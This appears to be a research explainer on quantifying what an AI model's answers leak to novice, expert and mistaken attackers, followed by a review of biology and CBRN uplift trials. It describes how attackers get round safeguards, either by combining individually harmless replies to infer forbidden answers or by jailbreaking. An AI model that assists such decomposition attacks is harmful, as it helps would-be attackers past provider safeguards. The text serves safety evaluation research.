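# Novice, Expert and Worst-Case Attackers in Measuring What an AI Model's Answers Leak

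## Why does leakage depend on what the attacker already knows?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a great deal of science and engineering to anyone who asks, and a small part of that knowledge would help someone do serious harm. The companies that provide these models try to withhold that part by training the models to refuse some requests and by adding filters that block suspicious prompts and replies. Leakage measures roughly how far a model's response still moves a reader towards an answer that the provider wanted to withhold.

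Leakage is how far a response moves a reader toward the answer, so it depends on how much the reader already knows. The same response can give one reader most of the answer and add almost nothing for another who nearly had it. To measure a response's leakage, we must therefore first assume something about what the reader knows.

A forbidden question is one whose correct answer the provider does not want an attacker to learn. An attacker is a person, with or without tools, who wants that answer in order to do harm. The attacker's prior, p, is the probability they give to the correct answer before seeing the model's response, and the posterior, p', is the probability they give it afterward. An attacker who faces four possible answers and has no idea which is right has a prior of 0.25, while one who is almost sure of the right answer has a prior close to 1.

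*A False Sense of Safety* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea of information with the game Twenty Questions, which also shows why leakage depends on what the attacker already knows. One player picks a number from 1 to 100, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. "Is it between 1 and 50?" is a good first question because either answer halves the possibilities, which information theorists call one bit of information. "Is it between 1 and 10?" gives slightly less than half a bit on average, because nine times in ten the answer is no, which rules out only ten numbers. Now suppose the guesser has overheard that the number is below 40. If she asks whether it is between 1 and 50, she gets the same yes she would have got without the hint, but she learns nothing from it because she already knew the answer.

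### Judging the response or judging the gain

Many safety tests do not take the reader into account. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same work, describes the usual test at the time. A tester tries to make the model produce text that is harmful on its face, often with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards). A judge, which may be another language model, then rules the reply acceptable or unacceptable, and the tester reports how often the attempts succeeded. Glukhov, Han and colleagues call an attacker who wants an unacceptable reply a security adversary. To stop this attacker, the provider only has to prevent the model from producing forbidden text.

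They contrast this with an inferential adversary, who will use any reply that helps in working out the answer, whatever the reply looks like. Their example is fraud against elderly people. A careful model will refuse to explain how to commit it, but may readily explain how to gain someone's trust or which scams commonly target the elderly, advice that a worried daughter might want. A would-be fraudster can combine these replies to work out how to commit the fraud, even though each one passes the judge.

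A judge who looks only at the text can also make the opposite error, counting a reply as a failure when it brings nobody closer to doing harm. Such a reply may be full of alarming laboratory vocabulary but contain nothing true, or nothing its reader did not already know.

Glukhov and colleagues therefore compare the attacker's belief in the correct answer before and after the exchange. This isolates what they call marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what the attacker could have managed with the internet and other available models. The prior represents that baseline in the calculation. If ten minutes with a search engine would have settled the question, a prior of 0.25 counts information the attacker could have found by searching as leakage from the model.

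### The definition

There are several ways to compare an attacker's beliefs before and after a response. The crudest is to check whether the attacker's best guess went from wrong to right. Suppose an attacker facing a question with four options assigns a probability of 0.40 to the correct one and 0.20 to each of the others. If a response raises the 0.40 to 0.95, the attacker now has an answer worth acting on instead of a hunch, but this measure shows no change because the best guess was already right.

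A finer comparison takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two beliefs, log2(p'/p), which information theorists call pointwise mutual information. It counts how many times the belief has doubled, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 each count as one bit. But some doublings hardly matter. An attacker whose belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and one whose belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009 both gain about 3.17 bits, because both beliefs have grown ninefold. The first attacker is now fairly confident of the answer, while the second still puts the odds against it at about 110 to one.

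Glukhov and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the logarithm by the final belief:

leakage = p' log2(p'/p)

This quantity is called impermissible information leakage. Its definition does not fix the base of the logarithm, but base 2 gives the result in bits. The move from 0.1 to 0.9 now leaks 0.9 × 3.17, or about 2.85 bits. The move from 0.001 to 0.009 leaks 0.009 × 3.17, or about 0.03 bits, a hundred times less.

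The weighting is a judgement about harm and does not follow from a theorem. It suits an attacker who gets one attempt and must be confident before spending money or running a risk, but it is less suitable for one who can test candidates with little effort. If a response cuts a list of a thousand equally likely candidates to about 111, it saves that attacker nearly nine tenths of the work, yet the leakage comes to only 0.03 bits. The measure therefore treats early progress of this kind as close to harmless.

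Belief in wrong answers is deliberately left out of the sum, unlike in ordinary mutual information, which averages over every answer the attacker might come to believe. Under ordinary mutual information, a model that left an attacker firmly convinced of something false could count as a failed defence, because the attacker's beliefs have changed a great deal. That outcome is perfectly acceptable to the provider, and the leakage here is zero because the attacker's final belief in the correct answer is zero. A response that lowers that belief without eliminating it gives a slightly negative figure, such as about −0.13 bits for a fall from 0.25 to 0.10.

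Some forbidden questions have many correct answers. For example, many different programs could satisfy a request for malware. For such questions, Glukhov and colleagues calculate p' log2(p'/p) for each correct answer and add the results. The examples below use only the simplest case, a multiple-choice question with one correct option.

### One answer, two readers

In this example with invented numbers, a forbidden question has four options and the model gives a stated answer, meaning it names the correct option outright. Everyone who reads the reply ends up 95 per cent sure of the answer, leaving 5 per cent for the chance that the model is wrong. A novice, with little or no training in the field, started with a blind guess at 25 per cent, while an expert with professional training started at 90 per cent.

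novice: 0.95 × log2(0.95 / 0.25) ≈ 1.83 bits

expert: 0.95 × log2(0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.07 bits

The novice gains about 25 times as much as the expert from the same sentence. Both end at 0.95, so both logarithms have the same weight, and the difference comes entirely from their priors.

A better answer would not have leaked much more to the expert. Even a response that left her completely certain would leak only log2(1/0.90), about 0.15 bits, because she had no more than that left to learn. The maximum for the novice, who guesses blindly among four options, is 2 bits. A tester who recruited only experts would therefore report that the response leaks almost nothing, while one who recruited only novices would report nearly 2 bits. Both results would be valid, because the testers measured the same response on people with different prior knowledge.

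Having trained and untrained readers both finish at 0.95 is a simplification. It is most defensible when the response states the answer, because reading a stated answer takes no training. A partial hint, which makes the correct answer more likely without settling it, may well leave the two readers at different values.

Computer security researchers faced the problem of the attacker's beliefs earlier, when they tried to measure how much a program's behaviour reveals about a secret such as a password. They traditionally measured how far the attacker's uncertainty fell. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, object that an attacker may make assumptions about the secret that are false. For example, an attacker who is sure of the wrong password has no uncertainty to reduce, despite being far from the truth. They call the attacker's beliefs "an unavoidable aspect of any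 satisfactory definition of leakage", and they model how those beliefs change as the attacker watches the program run.

When leakage is measured by the distance between the attacker's belief and the truth, more information can flow to the attacker than is needed to store the password. *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) discusses this odd result using an example with three possible passwords. The explanation given is that the attacker started with a belief more mistaken than equal odds on all three, and that correcting a mistake takes extra information.

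Leakage as Glukhov and colleagues define it behaves in the same way. Two bits are enough to record which of four options is correct. But suppose an attacker has read something false on a forum and gives the correct option a probability of only 0.05. If the stated answer raises that probability to 0.95, as it does for the other attackers, the leakage is about 4.04 bits, more than double the novice's. Attackers who know less than the expert therefore include at least two different kinds of people, those with no opinion and those with a wrong one.

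### The prior set

A provider cannot see who will type the next prompt, so a guarantee about leakage has to cover attackers who start with different knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues write Φ for the prior set, the collection of attacker priors to which a measurement or guarantee applies.

Their guarantee, which they call information censorship, is defined in two steps. The first step fixes one attacker and a series of prompts. Models and filters can both involve chance, so the same prompts may produce different responses, and the leakage is averaged over the possible responses to give the expected leakage for that attacker. The second step finds the largest expected leakage across all the attackers in Φ and all the prompts they might choose within a fixed number of attempts. A defence meets the guarantee if this largest value is at or below ε, a limit set in advance. Because leakage is not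 averaged over attackers, a single attacker whose expected leakage exceeds ε is enough to break the guarantee, even if all the others gain little.

The four-option question shows how much depends on what Φ contains. Suppose each attacker gets one prompt, and a filter lets the stated answer through half the time and otherwise returns an empty reply. Suppose also that no attacker learns anything from an empty reply, which Glukhov and colleagues also assume in the 2024 version. The expected leakage is then half of what the stated answer leaks.

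| Attacker | Prior | Leakage when the answer gets through (bits) | Expected leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Novice | 0.25 | 1.83 | 0.91 |
| Attacker with a false belief | 0.05 | 4.04 | 2.02 |

Suppose the limit is 0.5 bits, another invented figure. If Φ contains only the expert, the largest expected leakage is 0.04 bits and the filter meets the guarantee. Adding the novice to Φ raises the largest value to 0.91 bits, so the filter fails. Adding the attacker with the false belief raises it to four times the limit. The model, the question and the filter are the same in all three cases. A provider who wants to pass with all three attackers in Φ must block the answer much more often, which denies it to some ordinary users who had good reasons to ask.

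The definition of the guarantee does not specify what Φ should contain. In the 2024 version, Glukhov and colleagues say that Φ represents the attackers' background knowledge, and they suggest stronger restrictions on it as one way to improve defences in future work. They also ask that tests like these state their "assumptions on adversary background". The 2025 version keeps Φ in the definition and leaves its contents open. For their own measurements, they used small language models as the attackers, so the priors came from those models. This is a reasonable way to obtain numbers, but it gives no reason to think that a human attacker would start with the same priors.

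The mathematics works for any Φ, but a provider applying it to a real model has to decide whether Φ should include the blind guesser, the trained chemist or the reader of bad forums. The provider also has to be able to defend that choice to someone who would have chosen differently.

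## Who learns most from the same answer?

No one kind of attacker always gains the most from a response, so a provider choosing its prior set can't guard against one kind and know that everyone else would gain less. In the four-option example, the novice gained about 25 times as much as the expert, but the response named the answer outright, and both readers understood and believed it equally well. When a response only hints at the answer, or when one reader understands more of it, someone other than the novice can gain the most. The attacker who gains the most bits may also still be far from able to do any harm. The figures below are invented for illustration, except where they come from a named source.

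### Stated answers

If every reader of a stated answer finishes at 0.95, as in that example, the leakage is 0.95 × log2(0.95/p), where p is the reader's prior, and each halving of p adds 0.95 bits. Someone guessing among a thousand equally likely candidates gains 9.40 bits, compared with 1.83 for the novice with four options. So when readers believe a stated answer, the novice gains most, and the gain has no upper limit because a prior can be arbitrarily close to zero.

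### Partial hints

The strength of a partial hint is its likelihood ratio, k, which is how many times more likely the response is when a given answer option is correct than when it is wrong. If a model makes a certain remark 80 per cent of the time when an option is correct and 20 per cent of the time when it is wrong, the remark has a k of 4.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A prior of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and the hint multiplies those odds by k. Turning the new odds back into a probability gives

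p' = kp / (1 + (k − 1)p)

Doctors use the same arithmetic to interpret tests. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, reports estimates for the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart trace recorded during exercise. A dip of at least 1 millimetre in one segment of the trace occurs in 64.9 per cent of patients with significant coronary heart disease and 14.8 per cent of those without it, so k is about 4.4. The dip raises a 1 per cent chance of disease only to about 4 per cent. It raises a 50 per cent chance to 81 per cent, which may well change the treatment. A patient already at 90 per cent moves to about 98 per cent, but the doctor had probably decided what to do before the test.

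Hints to attackers follow the same pattern. The table compares a hint where k = 4 to a stated answer that leaves every reader at 0.95.

| Prior | Belief after the hint | Leakage from the hint (bits) | Leakage from the stated answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 9.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The attacker who started at 0.001 gains the most from the stated answer and the least from the hint. The leakage formula multiplies a logarithm by a weight, which is the final belief. After the hint, the logarithm is largest for the attacker who started at 0.001, whose belief nearly quadrupled, but the weight is only 0.004. For the attacker who started at 0.90, the weight is close to 1, but the logarithm is small because the belief could not grow much. The product is largest for an attacker who started between these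 two.

Calculus finds the exact place. Write s for 1 + (k − 1)p. The leakage is then (kp/s) × log2(k/s), and its slope with respect to p is zero when

s + ln s = 1 + ln k

where ln is the natural logarithm. For k = 4 the solution is s ≈ 1.80, which corresponds to a prior of about 0.27 and a leakage of about 0.68 bits.

Who has a prior of 0.27 depends on the question. With four options, a novice who guesses blindly starts at 0.25, almost exactly at the peak, and so gains about as much as anyone can. But most real questions don't list options. If a question has a thousand plausible answers, the novice starts at 0.001. Someone with a prior near 0.27, perhaps a student with some relevant training, has already narrowed the answers to about four. This half-informed attacker gains about 85 times as much from the hint as the novice does. A provider who tested the hint only on complete beginners and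 leading specialists would miss the person it helps most.

This result depends partly on weighting by the final belief. The logarithm alone would again rank the attacker with the lowest prior first. But the plain rise in belief, p' − p, has no such weight and also peaks at a middle prior. For k = 4 it is largest at a prior of one third, where the hint raises the belief to two thirds.

As evidence gets stronger, the peak moves towards people who know less.

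| Strength of the evidence (k) | Prior with the largest leakage | Leakage at that prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 57 | 0.05 | 2.93 |
| 19,000 | 0.0004 | 9.82 |

The last two rows correspond to stated answers. Suppose a model names the correct option 95 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the others. With four options, its answer has a k of 57. With a thousand candidates, k is about 19,000, because a mistaken model has 999 wrong answers to choose from and would rarely give any particular one. A blind guesser who applies Bayes' rule ends at exactly 0.95 in both cases. The expert who started at 0.90 on the four-option question ends slightly higher, at 0.998, for a leakage of 0.15 bits. The assumption that everyone finishes at 0.95 is therefore sound for people who don't know the answer and nearly right for the expert, but it fails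 badly for people who believe something false.

### When one reader understands more

So far, every reader has drawn the same evidence from the same words. Suppose instead that a hint describes the right option as the only lanthanide among the four. A chemist can cross out the other three at once, but someone who doesn't know the word learns almost nothing until they look it up. So k is large for the chemist and close to 1 for the other reader.

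This difference can outweigh the difference in priors. For example, a novice with a prior of 0.25 might get a k of 1.5 from a technical hint, while an expert with a prior of 0.40 gets a k of 50. The question is hard enough that even the expert was unsure.

novice: belief rises from 0.25 to 0.33, leakage ≈ 0.14 bits

expert: belief rises from 0.40 to 0.97, leakage ≈ 1.24 bits

The expert gains about nine times as much as the novice, despite knowing more at the start. The novice would need a k of about 10 to gain as much.

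We can make the same comparison with real figures from the heart trace. A dip of 2.5 millimetres or more occurs in 19.5 per cent of patients with the disease and 0.5 per cent of those without it, a k of 39. Someone who can tell only that the test is positive has to use a k of 4.4. If the patient's chance of disease starts at 25 per cent, seeing a dip this large raises it to 93 per cent, while knowing only that the test is positive raises it to 59 per cent. Benish finds that, for most starting probabilities, sorting the results into positive and negative discards about a third of the information the test gives on average.

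*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a reader's ability. Its opening example is encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's information theory, the standard theory, these messages hold a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone without that computing power. Xu and colleagues therefore fix the set of prediction methods a reader can use and measure how much the message improves the best prediction of the secret those methods can make. Under this definition, decrypting a message increases the information it gives a reader, whereas in the standard theory no processing can add information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), information also depends on the observer, so the same object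 can look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power.

Xu and colleagues prove that a reader with a wider set of methods never predicts worse, with or without the message. A reader's gain is how much the message improves their predictions. Since the expert is ahead both before and after reading, either the expert or the novice can gain more.

Both works concern limits on computation, so applying them to people who lack training is an analogy, but it suggests how a novice might catch up. An attacker who pastes a technical hint into another chatbot and asks for a plain explanation is rather like someone who has found the decryption key. If the explanation raised the novice's k from 1.5 to 50, the leakage would rise from 0.14 to 1.81 bits, well above the expert's 1.24. The largest gains go to people who know little but can understand what they read, and tools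 that explain things may make such people more common.

Research on leakage from computer programs usually sets this difference aside. Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*, describe the usual assumption that the attacker knows how likely each output is for every possible value of the secret. Clarkson and colleagues even give the attacker the program's source code, which they call a conservative assumption. It is conservative for chatbots too, since at any given prior a larger k means more leakage from a hint that points the right way. But a tester who assumes that novices read like specialists would overestimate what novices learn.

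Measured leakage can vary with the language model that plays the attacker. Glukhov and colleagues had two small models use the same method to question a larger one about hazardous biology and chemistry. Average leakage on biology was 0.95 with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the attacker and 0.59 with Llama-8B-Instruct. On chemistry it was 0.48 and 0.38. Reading ability cannot explain the whole difference, because each attacker also wrote its own questions and had its own priors. Chance could also account for much of the gap on biology, where the standard errors were 0.22 and 0.09.

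The next section covers trials, which are needed to measure how much human novices and experts differ in what they learn from a model's answers.

### From bits to harm

Even a correct ranking by leakage is a poor guide to who becomes dangerous. Benish points out that information theory does not measure what an outcome means or is worth. Learning that a patient with a 50–50 chance of survival has died conveys one bit, the same as learning that a fair coin has landed heads.

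Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, each of which depends on answering a different forbidden question, and the project fails if any step goes wrong. Suppose also that an attacker's chance of getting a step right equals their belief in the correct choice. This is a simplification, because an attacker who always chose the option they thought most likely would do better whenever that option was correct. At every step, a model's answers raise the expert's belief in the correct choice from 0.90 to 0.95 and the novice's from 0.25 to 0.60.

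| | Leakage per step (bits) | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.07 | 35% | 60% |
| Novice | 0.76 | 0.0001% | 0.6% |

The novice gains ten times as many bits as the expert at each step and still fails more than 99 times in 100. The expert gains very little at each step, but small errors compound over ten steps, so removing half of the expert's remaining errors takes the whole project from probably failing to probably succeeding.

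The result depends on the attacker finding out only at the end whether the project worked. If each mistake instead shows immediately, and the attacker can repeat a step until it works, with the same chance of success each time, the novice needs about 17 attempts on average to finish all ten steps, down from 40 without the model. The expert needs 10.5, down from 11.1. In this case the novice benefits more, and the main remaining obstacle is what the attacker loses with each failed attempt. An assessor therefore needs to know how attackers find out about mistakes, as well as what they already know, to decide whom a model helps most.

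Computer security researchers found a similar mismatch between bits and danger. *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information* (Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, 2016) retells an example by Smith that compares two programs. In a version with a secret number 16 binary digits long, one program prints the whole number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1, while the other always prints the last three digits. The second program leaks more on average, 3 bits against about 2.17, but the first is more dangerous when the attacker has a single guess. That attacker has about a one in eight chance of guessing the secret after seeing the first program's output, and only a one in 8,192 chance after seeing the second's. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) explains that the average suits a communication channel used many times, whereas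 the attacker sees only one output, or a few.

The remedy in that field is a gain function, which scores each guess the attacker might make against each possible value of the secret. Leakage is then measured by comparing the best score the attacker can expect before and after seeing the output. For the ten-step project, the score could be 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise.

For the same payoff, leakage can be measured as a difference or a ratio, and Zarrabian and Sadeghi define it both ways. The expert gains more by difference, 0.25 compared with 0.006 for the novice. The novice gains more by the logarithm of the ratio, 12.6 bits compared with 0.78 for the expert, because the novice's chance of success has grown more than six thousandfold from almost nothing. The difference is the better guide to harm, since it is the number of additional successes to expect for each attacker who tries.

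### The confidently mistaken attacker

In the previous section, the attacker with a false belief still gave the correct option a probability of 0.05. A more confident attacker might put 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of the other three, including the correct one. If a stated answer raises this attacker's probability for the correct option to 0.95, the leakage is 0.95 × log2(0.95/0.01), about 6.2 bits, more than three times the blind guesser's 1.83.

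Judged by certainty alone, the mistaken attacker would count as an expert. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is 2 bits for the blind guesser, 0.63 bits for an expert who puts 0.90 on the right option and splits the rest evenly, and 0.24 bits for the mistaken attacker. For this reason, Clarkson and colleagues treat certainty and accuracy as separate properties of a belief, and they measure leakage by accuracy.

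Their example is an attacker who assigns a probability of 0.98 to the password being A, and 0.01 each to B and C. The attacker tries A. If A is correct, the program confirms what the attacker already thought, and only 0.03 bits flow. If the password is actually C, the program rejects A, and the attacker's belief in C rises from 0.01 to 0.50. Their measure, the logarithm of the ratio of the new belief to the old one, without the weight, gives 5.64 bits. The attacker's uncertainty has also risen, from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so measuring the leak by the fall in uncertainty would miss it.

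However, the attacker has to believe the program, and the figure of 6.2 bits for the stated answer also depends on this. Someone who is 97 per cent sure of a different answer has reason to doubt a model that contradicts them. If they know that the model is right 95 per cent of the time on such questions, the answer has a k of 57, and Bayes' rule raises their belief in the correct option from 0.01 to only 0.37. They still think their original choice is more likely, at 0.62. The leakage is 1.90 bits, hardly more than the blind guesser's.

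An attacker learns even less from an unreliable source. Clarkson and colleagues also consider a faulty password checker that gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. When it correctly rejects A, the attacker's belief in C rises to about 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the reliable checker. The leakage, weighted by final belief, is only 0.23 bits.

Partial hints help mistaken attackers very little. The hint with a k of 4 raises a belief from 0.01 to 0.04 and leaks 0.08 bits, compared with 0.68 bits for the blind guesser. A hint can even strengthen the mistake. In an example from Hamadou and colleagues, the secret is a number from 0 to 3, and a program reveals only whether it is in the lower or upper half. The attacker is convinced that the number is odd, giving 1 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1. If the number is 0, the program truthfully reports the lower half, the attacker becomes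 certain that the number is 1, and the leakage is zero.

So the same attacker can learn the most or nearly the least, depending on whether the response names the answer and whether the attacker trusts it. Anyone who includes mistaken attackers in a prior set has to specify both how wrong they are and how readily they change their minds. They also need a lower limit on the prior, because otherwise an attacker can always be more mistaken and the largest leakage from a believed answer is infinite. Clarkson and colleagues set such a limit by requiring every possible answer to keep at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have under equal odds. With four options and a fraction of 0.04, no prior can fall below 0.01, and a believed answer that raises the attacker's probability for that option to 0.95 leaks at most the 6.2 bits above.

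A large leakage figure for a mistaken attacker can also mislead. Hamadou and colleagues compare two attackers watching the same program, measuring leakage by the growth in the chance that each attacker's best guess is right. For an attacker with accurate beliefs, that chance rises from 49 to 98 per cent, a leakage of 1 bit. For one with badly mistaken beliefs, it rises from 1 to 51 per cent, a leakage of 5.65 bits, most of it from correcting the false belief. The attacker with the smaller leakage ends up almost certain to guess the secret, while the other has about an even chance. Hamadou and colleagues conclude that leakage alone is a poor measure of how safe the secret is, and that the attacker's remaining uncertainty is a better one.

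## What have trials with novices and experts found?

Novices have gained a great deal from language models on written biology questions, but much less, if anything, in the laboratory. Experts have also gained on written tasks, but almost no trial allows a fair comparison of the two groups' gains.

These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than a control group performs without it. The control groups could all use the internet, so their scores reflect both what people already knew and what they could find by searching. A control group's score therefore roughly corresponds to the prior, and the score of the group with the model to the posterior.

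### Experts and students with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early trial that is still the closest thing to a direct comparison of experts with less trained people. In the trial, 100 people attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half were biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. Specialists who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

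With GPT-4, the average accuracy score rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Average completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, so chance could account for all of them. OpenAI adds that a test of total accuracy alone, without the correction, would have been significant, but it does not say for which group. With 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects.

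The experts gained three and a half times as much accuracy as the students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which sometimes refused. A text search found refusals in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts', and the students spent a lot of time trying to get round the safeguards. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

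The scoring rule may have widened the gap further. Anyone who missed a basic step received no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, so a student who went wrong early got no credit for useful information the model had given about later steps. The rule is realistic, because a real project would also fail at the basic step, but it favours people who already know the basics.

OpenAI contrasts its result with a study by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that language models did not yet improve access to such information. The RAND participants worked in teams, for longer, and without the research version of GPT-4. OpenAI also questions whether statistical significance is the right standard. Significance tests guard mainly against false alarms, and in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

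### Novices on written tasks

Later trials gave novices better models and much more time. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, most with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered questions from six test sets, alternating between internet only and internet plus several models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, with or without the models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

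Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for novices without them, which is about three and a half times as high. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer.

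Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four test sets for which expert scores existed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology, the novices scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2 per cent. On a similar test about handling human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3 per cent and the experts 31.0 per cent. The experts did better on laboratory techniques in molecular biology, scoring 32.5 per cent to the novices' 25.3 per cent.

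The experts, however, worked without language models and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. So a novice with several models and more time can outscore an unaided specialist, but the trial did not test how much the models would have helped the specialist.

The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent on its own, nearly twice the score of the novices who used models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices often failed to use the models effectively or did not rely on them enough. In the earlier examples, everyone who reads a stated answer finishes at 0.95. These novices finished far below that, partly because the models were often wrong and partly because the novices did not always follow correct answers.

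Participants also rated their own confidence every half hour, which is as close as any of these trials came to recording beliefs. Both groups were badly overconfident. When people with models said they were 100 per cent sure, they scored about 45 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for people without models who were equally sure. With a model's help, some novices had become confidently mistaken, like the attackers described in the previous section. An evaluator who used stated confidence as the posterior would therefore badly overestimate what these novices had learned.

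In one long virology task, the models made no measurable difference. The internet-only group scored 58.2 per cent and the group with models scored 53.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect that this removed the models' advantage because nobody had to find the right source. If they are correct, this is a small example of how much a model's benefit depends on the prior, since the same kinds of people gained nothing from the same models once they all had the most useful document. The evidence is weak because the researchers mistakenly left a required section out of the participants' instructions and some of the models refused to help.

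Trials using written plans have given more mixed results than those using written questions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than a control group with only internet access. The groups were small, with 8 to 10 people each according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers.

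In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger planning trial, with 527 non-experts and an unreleased model. Each participant worked in one of the four CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In the first three, non-experts had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. The nuclear group needed no training.

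The trial measured two kinds of help. Generative uplift is the improvement when a model helps someone create a plan from scratch. Gupta and colleagues measured it by comparing plans from people who had the model from the start with plans from people who had only the internet. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when a model helps someone refine a plan they already have. To measure this, the researchers had one group write plans without the model on the first day and revise them with it on the second, then compared each person's two versions. The non-experts in the second case start from a different point, because someone with a draft has already settled some of the questions that a person starting from scratch still faces.

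Specialists rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which plans involved the model. Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as material only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement on the same rating, by at least a tenth of its scale. The radiological field met this threshold, but the chemical, biological and nuclear fields did not. In the chemical field, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but not enough to count, and did not improve their science. Amazon, where several of the researchers work, then added safeguards to the model, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift in any field.

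In at least one field, the generative and revisionist results moved significantly in opposite directions, so a model can evidently help people at one starting point and hinder them at another. The rule requires both comparisons to pass, so it would not detect a model that helped only people who already had a draft.

The revisionist figure also does not isolate the model's contribution, because no group revised its plans without the model. A second day and a fresh look might improve a plan anyway. The generative comparison avoids this problem because both sides had one day.

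### Novices in the laboratory

A plan that looks good on paper can still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

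Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 people to use only the internet. The preregistered main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) succeeded in all three.

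This result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It gives good reason to doubt the large effect the planners assumed, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

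Results on the individual tasks show some signs that the model helped. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. The model group also finished the task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

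Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end would mean that access reduces the success rate. They turned to this analysis only after the low completion rates had weakened the main one, so 1.4 is better read as a hypothesis to test in a future trial than as a finding.

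The trial also tested whether earlier experience of biology changed how much the models helped with cell culture, and found no sign that it did. This is one of the few direct tests of prior knowledge in any laboratory trial. But all the participants were novices, so their range of experience was too narrow to reveal much about specialists.

Two smaller trials provide little evidence either way. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor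 would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

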